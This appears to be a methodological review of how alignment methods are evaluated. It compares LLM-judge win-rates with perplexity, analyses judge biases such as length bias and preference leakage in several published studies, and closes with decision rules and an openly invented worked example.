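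Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against familiarity, because each model had a distinctive pattern of choices and should have found its own selections the most familiar. But every selection used the same prewritten sentences, which removed the differences in wording that perplexity mainly measures. The result is therefore equally consistent with a bias toward familiar wording. The effect of labels matters little for most win-rates, since judges are seldom told who wrote each text.

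In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against a simple familiarity account. They paired answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, and compared how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders with how often it chose a given third-party answer. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. If models generally find their own text the most predictable, familiarity alone should have led all 20 to favour their own answers.

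Predictability therefore seems to be one of several influences on judges' verdicts, and its strength varies by judge. There is good evidence that some open models favour predictable text more than people do, but the same claim about GPT-4 is still an inference from those models. When a method improves both win-rate and perplexity, it may have made two separate improvements, or both scores may reflect the same change in style.

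### When the judge also helped to train the model

A judge can give a model higher scores because the model was trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem "preference leakage" in *Preference Leakage*. The judge and the data generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a small student model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the three original models as judges.

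The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win-rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win-rate from both teachers. This is then averaged over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, its average win-rate is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
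|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that changing the judge would move a student's win-rate from about 62% to 38%, which is enough to reverse the result of most alignment papers. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 do not prove that either is impartial, since two judges that share a bias would also agree. Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore not be enough to avoid bias.

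These students learned by imitating answers, while many alignment methods learn from preferences. If GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers in the training data, the overlap between training and judging is more direct. The reward model learns to predict GPT-4's choices, the alignment method optimises for that reward, and GPT-4 then judges the result. The win-rate therefore partly measures how well the method learned GPT-4's preferences, and it could keep rising after people stop seeing any improvement. The original HH-RLHF labels avoid this problem because crowdworkers supplied them, but replacing them with a model's labels would bring it back.

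Leakage could also affect perplexity scores. A student trained on Gemini's answers might produce text to which Gemma, another Google model family, assigns unusually low perplexity. If Gemini were the judge and Gemma the scoring model, training on Gemini's answers could then improve both of the student's scores.

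## Four studies that report both scores

Four papers from 2023 to 2025 report both a win-rate and a perplexity for the same aligned models. Dong and colleagues did so for RAFT, and Liu and colleagues for DLMA, a method that needs no human labels. Tuan and Wang (2024) compared several training losses in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, and Quamar and colleagues tested their blockwise search, AdaSearch, in October 2025. OpenAI has since shut down the judge models used in the 2023 and 2024 papers, so those win-rates can no longer be reproduced with the same judges.

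| Study | Judge | Prompts judged | Kind of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 100 | Held-out |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2,000 per dataset | Outside, under GPT-3 |
| Tuan and Wang | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Not stated | Held-out |
| Quamar and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 300 per dataset | Outside, under Gemma-2-9B |

### RAFT (2023)

RAFT fine-tunes a model on the best of K answers to each prompt and repeats this until the reward levels off. Dong and colleagues compared it with PPO, starting both methods from their fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

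GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other counted as a win, and a win and a loss counted as a tie. Seven people also judged the pairs, without knowing which model had written which answer. The table shows how RAFT with K = 32 did against three opponents. The win-rates exclude ties, and 95% intervals from the usual formula are in brackets.

| Opponent | GPT-4: win/loss/tie | GPT-4 win-rate | People: win/loss/tie | Human win-rate |
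|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 65/32/3 | 67% (58–76) | 66/14/20 | 82.5% (74–91) |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 69/28/3 | 71% (62–80) | 44/32/24 | 58% (47–69) |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 48/37/15 | 56% (46–67) | 40/24/36 | 62.5% (51–74) |

Against PPO with β = 0.05, only GPT-4's interval excludes 50%, so the human verdicts are compatible with RAFT being no better than that version of PPO. They don't prove that GPT-4 was wrong, because its win-rate for RAFT is 13 points higher than the human one and the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points if the samples are treated as independent. Against PPO with β = 0.1, the gap is larger, and this time people favoured RAFT more strongly than GPT-4 did.

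Dong and colleagues describe both sets of verdicts as consistent with their automatic measures. The verdicts match those measures on the direction of every result, because RAFT with K = 32 won more often than it lost in all six comparisons, but they don't match on the finer ordering.

| Model | Mean reward | Held-out perplexity | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |
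| PPO, β = 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 125 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 146 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |

Of the two PPO models, the one with β = 0.05 has the worse perplexity but the higher human win-rate against RAFT, at 42% compared with 17.5% for the other. That 25-point gap is well outside the margin of error. GPT-4 ranked the two models in the opposite order, but they were only four points apart, which could easily be chance.

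If the three opponents are ranked by how well they did against RAFT with K = 32, the order from human judgments matches the reward column and the order from GPT-4's judgments matches the length column. Three opponents can be ranked in only six ways, so neither match is strong evidence. Still, GPT-4's order is what length bias would produce, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

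The perplexities favor RAFT only slightly. The fine-tuned starting model had a perplexity of 3.78, so both RAFT and PPO made the dataset's preferred answers harder to predict, though RAFT did so less. RAFT's perplexity is 3% lower than that of PPO with β = 0.1. Dong and colleagues also plot reward against perplexity, and RAFT has the better balance only when the reward exceeds about 1.85. They concede that PPO may be the better choice for a slight change to the model.

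Because of memory limits, PPO was trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the whole model. This may explain some of the difference in perplexity. The perplexities were also computed on held-out text, so they don't measure whether RAFT's own answers were fluent.

### DLMA (2024) and the practice it cites

DLMA has a model answer each question twice, once with a prompt that encourages a good answer and once with a prompt that encourages a bad one. It then scores the pair using the model's own probabilities and trains the model on the pair with a modified form of DPO that targets a wider gap between the answers when the score is higher.

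The score is

R = log[ π(a₁|p₊, q) / π(a₁|p₋, q) ] − log[ π(a₂|p₊, q) / π(a₂|p₋, q) ],

where q is the question, a₁ and a₂ are the answers written under the good prompt p₊ and the bad prompt p₋, and π is the model's probability. If switching from the bad prompt to the good one makes a₁ much more likely and a₂ much less likely, R is large and the label is probably right. Liu and colleagues found that this worked on text the model had written itself but was barely better than guessing on other text.

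GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 without explaining the score. The prompt listed harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and gave priority to whichever quality the dataset was meant to test. Liu and colleagues don't mention swapping the order of the answers. The table compares DLMA with its starting model, Llama2-7B. PKU-SafeRLHF is a preference dataset about safety.

| Dataset | Win/loss/tie (%) | Win-rate without ties | Perplexity, before → after |
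|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55/8/37 | 87% | 2.41 → 2.23 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 58/19/23 | 75% | 2.17 → 2.21 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 46/15/39 | 75% | 2.17 → 2.19 |

With 2,000 prompts, the first win-rate has a margin of error of about two points. How ties are counted matters far more, since the same verdicts give 55% if only wins count, 73.5% if a tie counts as half a win, and 92% if a tie counts as a full win. DLMA is clearly ahead of its starting model under all three conventions. The percentages in two rows for the 13-billion-parameter models add up to 110 and 90, so those rows contain misprints.

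The comparison with human-labelled data is much closer. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that DLMA could surpass RLHF, based on 40% wins, 38% losses and 22% ties. Without ties, the win-rate is 51.3%, with an interval from about 49% to 54%, so the data support a draw. DLMA's lead over DPO trained on human labels, 45% to 34%, is more convincing.

To show that GPT-4 is a reliable judge, they report that it agreed with people on 85% of pairs from the original dataset and 87% of the model-generated pairs. But the generated pairs came from prompts with opposite aims, so the two answers were often very different, which made agreement easier than it would be when comparing answers from two aligned models.

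Liu and colleagues conclude from the perplexity scores that DLMA's text "does not show a significant difference" from the baseline and that alignment therefore maintained text quality. They report no test, standard error or spread, so "significant" can't have its statistical meaning. A test might well have found differences. Suppose they scored 2,000 answers from each model and the paired differences in log-perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.4, a figure invented for illustration. The standard error would be 0.009, so the fall on PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.078 on the log scale, would be almost nine standard errors, and the rise on the harmlessness prompts would be about two.

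A rise of 2% is too small to matter to a reader even if it is real, so the figures support the weaker claim that DLMA caused no large loss of predictability, but not a claim about quality in general. Perplexity didn't track GPT-4's preferences among the other methods either. Context distillation, which trains a model to answer as if it had been given the good prompt, had the lowest perplexity on both HH-RLHF sets, at 2.16 and 2.02, but GPT-4 preferred DLMA to it on those sets by 51% to 22% and 43% to 18%.

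Liu and colleagues describe the perplexity check as common practice and cite *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023). RLCD also generates answers with opposite prompts and labels the one from the good prompt as preferred, then trains a preference model and runs PPO. The paper's main text reports human ratings and GPT-4 verdicts but no perplexity, so perplexity was at most a supplementary check there.

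Yang and colleagues' evaluation of RLCD is also a useful precedent because it compared human and GPT-4 judgments on a larger scale than Dong and colleagues' did. People rated 200 pairs per comparison on an eight-point scale, rescaled so that 4.5 means no preference, and GPT-4 made 1,000 forced choices. When the training data came from a 7-billion-parameter model, both clearly preferred RLCD on harmlessness to RLAIF, in which the model labels its own answers. People gave RLCD a score of 5.62, and GPT-4 chose it 84.8% of the time.

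People, however, rated RLCD and context distillation equal on harmlessness (4.51 for RLCD), while GPT-4 chose RLCD 69.7% of the time. When a 30-billion-parameter model generated the training data for story outlines, people slightly preferred RLCD to RLAIF (4.76), while GPT-4 chose RLAIF 64.1% of the time. A mean rating can differ from a win-rate because many narrow wins can offset a few heavy losses in the mean. With 1,000 verdicts, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so sampling error in GPT-4's verdicts doesn't explain either gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may disagree with people more as the models improve.

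### ExMATE and DPO (2024)

Tuan and Wang compared ways of training a model to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. They paid particular attention to ExMATE, a loss from the 2023 paper *CausalDialogue* by Tuan and other colleagues. ExMATE keeps the usual fine-tuning objective for the good answer and adds a penalty on the probability of the bad one.

They explain mathematically why DPO can raise held-out perplexity. DPO's loss depends only on the change in the good answer's log-probability minus the change in the bad answer's, so training can lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the bad one falls further. Suppose a good answer of 50 tokens loses 5 nats of log-probability and the bad answer loses 15. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the good answer's perplexity rises by 11%. The effect is strongest where the two answers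 share tokens. Once the bad answer is less likely than the good one, DPO tends to lower the probability of the shared tokens in both.

ExMATE's loss can be rewritten in terms of perplexity:

loss = log PPL(good answer) + β / PPL(bad answer).

The first term is the logarithm of the quantity that Tuan and Wang use to measure fluency. ExMATE therefore trains directly for a low score on that measure. Its low held-out perplexity shows that the training carried over to new examples, but isn't an independent check on the quality of the text. DPO has no such term, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure however good its answers are.

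Tuan and Wang report perplexity alongside agility, which is the probability of the good answer minus the probability of the bad one. On HH-RLHF, DPO had the highest agility but a much worse perplexity, while ExMATE improved both a little. If agility is computed exactly as defined, a few short answers would determine almost the whole average, because long answers have tiny probabilities. For example, a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 1/4 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

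They then generated answers with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and prompted GPT-4 Turbo to play the human in the conversation and pick its preferred response.

| Comparison | Better perplexity | Better agility | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMATE against DPO | ExMATE | DPO | 47% | 40% |
| ExMATE against fine-tuning, then DPO | ExMATE | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 32% | 36% |
| ExMATE, then DPO, against fine-tuning, then DPO | ExMATE, then DPO | ExMATE, then DPO | 56% | 38% |

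Tuan and Wang read this as evidence that both measures matter, because a method that is better on only one gets mixed verdicts, while a method that is better on both wins. The table fits that reading, but it contains only three comparisons. In the one with a clear winner, perplexity and agility improved together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The "+18% win rate" in the abstract is a net-win figure, 56% minus 38%. Excluding the remaining 6%, which are presumably ties, the win-rate is 59.6%.

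Tuan and Wang also don't report a sample size, so the main result could be solid or due to chance. With 100 comparisons, the confidence interval around 59.6% would run from just under 50% to about 70%, and with 300, from 54% to 65%.

Tuan and Wang report a remarkably high Cohen's kappa of 0.842 between GPT-4 and people on the same task. If GPT-4 and the people both gave verdicts in the proportions of the last row, they agreed on about 91% of comparisons, ties included, whereas Zheng and colleagues found 66% on MT-Bench. The pairs may have been easy, or there may have been few of them. Tuan and Wang don't say how many items or annotators they used, and with 50 items a kappa of 0.84 would have a margin of error of about 0.14.

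### AdaSearch (2025)

AdaSearch writes an answer in four blocks, drawing several candidates for each block and keeping the one with the highest reward before moving on. Its main schedule, "decay", draws the most candidates for the first block and fewer for each later one, on the theory that the opening of an answer matters most.

On the harmlessness and film-review tasks, each block has 32 tokens. One version of the decay schedule draws 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates, the growth schedule reverses that order, and the uniform schedule draws 30 each time. All three draw 120 blocks in total, the same number of tokens as best-of-N with N = 30. Quamar and colleagues tested eight models but report perplexity for only one, DeepSeek-7B. The table combines those figures with its win-rates against the starting model, averaging three variants each of the decay and growth schedules. HarmfulQA is a set of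 harmful questions, IMDb supplies the openings of film reviews, and GSM-8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Task and method | Win-rate | Perplexity | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA: starting model | – | 37.83 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| HarmfulQA: best-of-N | 78.0% | 34.80 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| HarmfulQA: decay | 86.9% | 10.65 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| HarmfulQA: uniform | 86.7% | 10.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
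| HarmfulQA: growth | 83.7% | 10.60 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| IMDb: starting model | – | 16.59 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| IMDb: best-of-N | 77.6% | 12.13 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| IMDb: decay | 88.7% | 12.03 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| GSM-8K: starting model | – | 12.94 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GSM-8K: best-of-N | 29.3% | 11.77 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GSM-8K: decay | 42.1% | 10.12 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs. Coherence is the average similarity between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences.

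**What the win-rates measure.** The paper's formula for the win-rate is

E[ 1{ r(x, y) > r(x, z) } ],

the share of cases in which the aligned model's answer y has a higher reward than the starting model's answer z. The figures in the results tables are something else. According to the appendix, they are wins divided by wins plus losses in forced choices by GPT-4.1, averaged over three shuffles. This is better evidence than the formula would have given, because AdaSearch selects for reward and would have been marked by its own selector. The two measures can also diverge. On HarmfulQA, the uniform schedule had a slightly lower mean reward than best-of-N (0.20 against 0.21) but a win-rate almost nine points higher.

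The prompt that Quamar and colleagues label "Helpfulness and Harmlessness" covers only harmlessness, so a polite refusal can beat a useful answer. This affects the claim that small models with AdaSearch match the alignment quality of models more than 50 times their size. With the decay schedule, Pythia-6.9B beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama in 71% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. A win under this prompt means that the answer was judged less harmful, which a much weaker model can achieve by saying less.

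The mathematics prompt gives first priority to a correct final answer with valid reasoning. If both answers are correct, it instructs GPT-4.1 to prefer the more detailed explanation and to strongly favour a longer response, which builds length bias into the judging. If neither answer is correct, GPT-4.1 must still choose one.

The mathematics results are odd in another way. Ties are impossible, so a win-rate of 42.1% against the starting model means that GPT-4.1 preferred the answers written without search more often. For Pythia-6.9B the win-rate is 19.1%. Quamar and colleagues attribute such figures to the smaller models' limited reasoning ability. That would explain a low share of correct answers, but not why a model with search loses heavily to the same model without it. Either the search made the answers worse or the column labelled as win-rate contains something else.

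If the label is right, the two scores conflict on GSM-8K. Perplexity fell from 12.94 to 10.12 and the reward nearly tripled, but the judge still preferred the original answers. On IMDb, best-of-N and the decay schedule have almost the same perplexity but win-rates 11 points apart. Of the three tasks, only HarmfulQA has both a large fall in perplexity and a high win-rate.

**What could explain the fall on HarmfulQA.** Quamar and colleagues take the drop from 37.83 to 10.65 as a sign that AdaSearch improves alignment without sacrificing fluency. The emphasis on early tokens can't be the cause, because the uniform and growth schedules reach the same perplexity. Selecting answers by reward isn't enough either, since best-of-N uses the same reward model and only gets to 34.80. Several explanations remain:

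- The answers may really be more fluent. The starting model's text could be garbled in places, and choosing block by block could remove bad stretches that best-of-N has to accept as part of a whole answer. The slight fall in coherence is no help to this explanation, although with no error bars it isn't strong evidence against it.
- More answers may be refusals. Stock phrases about not being able to help are easy to predict, and they also win under a prompt that asks only about harm. As printed, the diversity formula pools all the answers, so widespread stock phrases should have lowered it by more than 0.04. If the software computed diversity within each answer instead, the measure would miss phrases that recur from one answer to the next.
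- The answers may be longer, which tends to lower perplexity by itself. Longer texts also tend to repeat more word pairs, which fits the fall in diversity. Quamar and colleagues don't report length.
- A few broken answers may dominate the average. They give the formula for a single answer but not the way they combined 300 of them. Under an ordinary mean, two answers with a perplexity of about 4,100 among 298 at 10.65 would produce the starting model's 37.83.
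- The search may simply have moved further from the starting model. By the best-of-N formula, one choice among 30 answers gives a KL divergence of 2.4. Four successive choices among 30 blocks can add up to 9.7, and the decay schedule can reach 8.7. Equal compute is therefore not equal optimisation, and if the reward model happens to favour predictable text, the blockwise methods had more opportunity to exploit that.

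The IMDb results count against some simple technical causes. For example, if the blockwise software had always stored its text in a form that was easier for Gemma to predict, the gap between best-of-N and AdaSearch should have appeared there too. The published averages aren't enough to tell the remaining explanations apart. With the answers themselves, a reader could do so in an afternoon by counting the refusals, comparing the lengths and looking for outliers.

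The HarmfulQA figures support the conclusion that blockwise selection gave answers that GPT-4.1 rated less harmful than the starting model's and that were far more predictable under Gemma. The win-rate of 86.9%, with a margin of error of about four points, is clearly above best-of-N's 78.0%. The decay schedule's 0.2-point lead over the uniform one is negligible for this model.

### Asking about fluency directly (2026)

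Some papers from 2026 address problems that these studies left open. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports ordinary win-rate, length-controlled win-rate and answer length in one table for models trained with DPO. The same columns would have let readers of the RAFT or AdaSearch results judge how much of each win-rate came from longer answers.

Other papers ask a judge about fluency instead of inferring it from perplexity. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini compare two texts on fluency, grammar and readability, with ties allowed. A similar comparison on HarmfulQA could have distinguished a fluent refusal from a garbled answer, but the fluency check would then depend on a language model's judgment, as the win-rate already does.

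Human ratings can show whether that preference is a problem. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) checked its language-model judge against ratings by one author, who scored 60 pairs of texts for fluency and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which. The pairs covered three comparisons, with 20 pairs each. A win-rate from 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a check of this size could detect a badly wrong judge but not a moderately biased one.

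## Setting up an evaluation that uses both scores

Suppose a researcher has win-rates and outside perplexities for a new method and its baseline on the same prompts. The new method's win-rate may be above or below 50%, and its perplexity may be higher or lower than the baseline's. Each of these four combinations has more than one possible cause.

### Reading the four combinations

| Win-rate | Perplexity | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
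|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | Clearer writing, or stock phrases that the judge overrates | Count phrases shared by answers to different prompts, and have people judge the same pairs |
| Higher | Higher | More specific wording throughout, or a few broken answers among many good ones | Compare the median perplexity with the mean, and read the least predictable answers |
| Lower | Lower | Loops, or bland answers and needless refusals | Measure repetition within each answer, then count refusals |
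| Lower | Higher | A damaged model, or sound answers in an unfamiliar style | Test the model on tasks with checkable answers, and have people rate fluency |

Length should come before any of these checks, because longer answers tend to do better on both scores and shorter ones worse.

When win-rate and perplexity both rise, the median perplexity helps identify the cause. A change of style affects nearly every answer and so raises the median, while a handful of garbled answers can double the mean without changing the median. The top row is the easiest to misread because both numbers look good and the researcher has no obvious reason to check further.

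### Repetition, coherence and human reference text

The usual measure of repetition is the share of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens or words). Quamar and colleagues used word pairs (n = 2). *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* tested the single-word version (n = 1) on models that several methods had pushed toward a chosen topic. Across 48 combinations of model and method, that version's rank correlation with a judge's fluency ratings was 0.81, while perplexity's was 0. Many of the unfluent texts repeated in loops, which this measure detects well, so it may do less well on methods with subtler faults.

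Longer texts repeat common words more often, which lowers the share of distinct n-grams. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used a version of this measure that adjusts for the number of distinct n-grams expected at a given length. They also generated 16 answers to every prompt and compared them with one another. This detects a model that gives almost the same answer every time, even if no single answer is repetitive.

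"Coherence" has several definitions. Quamar and colleagues measured it as the similarity between neighbouring sentences. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) defines it as the average log-probability per token under a scoring model, given the prompt. This is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so a table that listed this coherence score and perplexity under the same scoring model would report one measurement twice.

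Garcés Arias tracked coherence and n-gram diversity over the course of each text and compared the curves for 250 machine-written texts with those for 50 human texts. Two people rated the machine-written texts for overall quality. Similarity to the human diversity curves correlated with the ratings at 0.54, and similarity to the human coherence curves at only 0.15. The curves may be unnecessary, because diversity at the end of the text correlated with the ratings at 0.51, and the 95% interval for the difference between 0.54 and 0.51 runs from −0.08 to 0.14. All the machine-written texts came from one model, and the two raters agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.32).

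MAUVE, another reference-based measure, compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. In the same study, nucleus sampling had the worst MAUVE score of five generation methods but the highest human ratings, while beam search had the second-best MAUVE score and the lowest ratings. The study used 50 texts per method, so this is weak evidence against MAUVE, but it shows why measures of resemblance to human text need checking against human ratings.

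### Should a fluency rating replace perplexity?

A researcher can use a judge to assess whether text is fluent. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 with an example at each level. The example at 0 is "Tree happy run sky computer always". The prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* asks the judge to compare two texts and allows ties. It also tells the judge not to penalise false claims or a casual tone, which separates fluency from accuracy and style.

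The argument for replacing perplexity with a judge's rating is that the rating measures fluency directly. A judge can mark down text that repeats itself and accept an unusual but well-written sentence, whereas perplexity rewards the repetition and penalizes the unusual sentence. In the topic-steering experiments, the fluency judge agreed with the paper's authors at a kappa of 0.62 on about 1,200 texts.

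Computing perplexity takes one pass through an open model, and anyone with the same text, weights and settings can reproduce the score almost exactly. A judge's ratings are harder to reproduce. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 texts three times, and the ratings matched 87.6% of the time. The company that runs a judge can also retire it, which would prevent others from rerunning the evaluation with the same judge.

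Fluency ratings can also fail badly. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges' ratings of news summaries with experts' ratings, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. The rubric may be partly to blame, since it asked for text without formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. Alpha is also lower for a judge that is consistently too strict, even if it ranks the summaries correctly. Simple classifiers trained on the judges' internal activations and the expert ratings reached 0.56 and 0.60, so the activations contained information about fluency that was missing from the scores.

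Perplexity is repeatable, but it can't establish whether text is fluent because it measures a different quality. Fluency ratings add little when nearly every answer gets full marks, as happened with the chat-trained models in the steering experiments. A sensible approach is to compute perplexity for every answer and run fluency comparisons on a random sample, plus the answers with extreme perplexities. People should judge some of that sample, because a single judge's fluency rating and overall verdict can share the same bias.

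### Panels of judges and checkable answers

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller ones from different model families. The panel outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, was less biased toward models from its own families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for repeated votes, nine judges are worth

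9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. On one dataset the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. A test on pairwise preferences, which is closer to a win-rate, gave 2.0 effective votes.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 judges provided only about two effective votes. When they started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate models whose errors were less similar, panel accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. For alignment papers, the better reason to use a panel is to reduce favouritism toward one model family, which requires leaving out judges from families that supplied the training data.

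Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without relying on the judge's preferences. Kanai and colleagues also tested their method on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests panels of judges against labels from running database queries. These tasks can show when alignment has damaged a model's abilities, but they cover only part of what people want from a chatbot.

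An evaluation can cover more by scoring separate criteria. Janiak and colleagues compared alignment methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (offering a useful alternative when refusing). DPO did well on factuality and safety, while PPO best combined conciseness with proactivity. Their judge agreed with people on 98.4% of safety verdicts but only 63.2% of conciseness verdicts, so its reliability on one criterion does not carry over to another.

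### Three decision rules

**A weighted sum** combines the scores into one number, but the ranking can depend on the units. Suppose method C has a win-rate of 60% and a perplexity of 12, and method D has 55% and 8. Subtracting perplexity from the win-rate in percentage points puts C ahead, 48 to 47. With the win-rates written as 0.60 and 0.55, D is ahead, −7.45 to −11.4. A scoring model that gives each text the same total probability but uses tokens twice as long would square both perplexities, to 144 and 64, and D would then be ahead in percentage points too.

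Rescaling each score from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best makes the result depend on which other methods are in the table. If we add method E, with a win-rate of 50% and a perplexity of 13, and weight the rescaled scores equally, C totals 1.2 and D totals 1.5. If E's perplexity were 40 instead, C would total 1.875 and D would still total 1.5, even though the original scores of C and D had not changed.

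Ratios also weight their scores implicitly. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides the square of the share of word pairs that are distinct by the logarithm of perplexity. A 10% increase in that share therefore cancels a 21% increase in log-perplexity, and the formula alone doesn't justify that trade-off.

The weights in a composite score can be set using human ratings. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) tuned a composite of perplexity, coherence and diversity to match people's ratings, and penalised extreme values. An untuned version had the highest correlation, 0.61, in the September 2026 study of human reference text. This is fair support for using composites to rank similar texts, but the 2024 paper warns that its scaling limits and penalties may not carry over to other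 settings.

**A Pareto comparison** uses both scores without weighting them into one. The researcher runs each method at several settings, such as different values of β, and plots win-rate against perplexity. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Comparing whole curves also prevents a method from winning just because someone tuned it more carefully.

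Often neither method dominates. The 2024 paper compared 354 combinations of model and generation settings, and only a very small percentage of pairs had a clear winner on all three measures. A method can also be on the Pareto front by chance. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) provide a significance test for this kind of comparison in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. By their count, the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

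To pass a **band test**, a model needs a better win-rate and a perplexity within limits that the researcher sets beforehand from human-written answers to similar prompts. The whole confidence interval for perplexity should fall within those limits. Failing to find a difference from the baseline is not enough, because a large change can go undetected in a small sample.

The researcher still has to choose the band's width, but does so before seeing the results. Aligned models often write more predictably than people do, as Mistral did in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, so the baseline may already fall outside the band. In that case, the researcher can require the new method to be no further from the human figure than the baseline is.

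The band test is suited to deciding whether to adopt a method, and the Pareto comparison to studying how a method behaves across its settings. A weighted sum is hard to justify unless the weights come from people's ratings of similar text.

### An invented evaluation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher is deciding whether to replace an existing alignment method with a new one. Both methods start from the same Llama model. The judge is an OpenAI model and the scoring model is a Qwen model, so the two scores come from different model families.

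Before generating anything, the researcher chooses 500 prompts that have human-written answers and computes the perplexity of those answers, given the prompts. Half of the perplexities fall between 9 and 22. To pass, the new method needs an average perplexity within that range and a win-rate whose whole confidence interval is above 50%. To keep length from affecting perplexity, the researcher scores only the first 150 tokens of every answer, including the human ones. The researcher averages log-perplexities before converting back, so that a few broken answers don't dominate the result.

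The judge compares each pair in both orders. The new method wins both times on 285 prompts and loses both times on 145, and the verdict reverses on 70. Counting a reversal as half a win gives

(285 + 35) / 500 = 64%.

Three people also compare the answers to 150 randomly chosen prompts, and the majority prefers the new method on 93 of them (62%). The judge's win-rate on the same prompts is 64%. The 2-point gap has a margin of error of 7.6 points, so the judge's win-rate could be almost 10 points too high, but the new method would still be ahead.

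To compute the error bars, a program draws 500 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each prompt's verdicts and both perplexities together, and recomputes both scores from the sample. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results for each score as the error bar.

| Measure | New method | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
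| Judge's win-rate | 64.0% (60.1–67.9) | 36.0% (32.1–39.9) |
| Human win-rate, 150 prompts | 62% (54–70) | 38% (30–46) |
| Perplexity | 7.2 (6.9–7.6) | 11.7 (11.1–12.3) |

Keeping the prompts paired also gives an interval for the difference in perplexity. The new method's perplexity is 38% lower, with an interval from 36% to 41%.

The new method has a higher win-rate and lower perplexity than the existing method, so a weighted sum picks it whatever the weights, and it dominates in a Pareto comparison at these settings. The band test rejects it because its perplexity of 7.2 is well below 9. The results differ because the weighted sum counts every fall in perplexity as an improvement, while the band test treats a large enough fall as a sign that the text has become too predictable.

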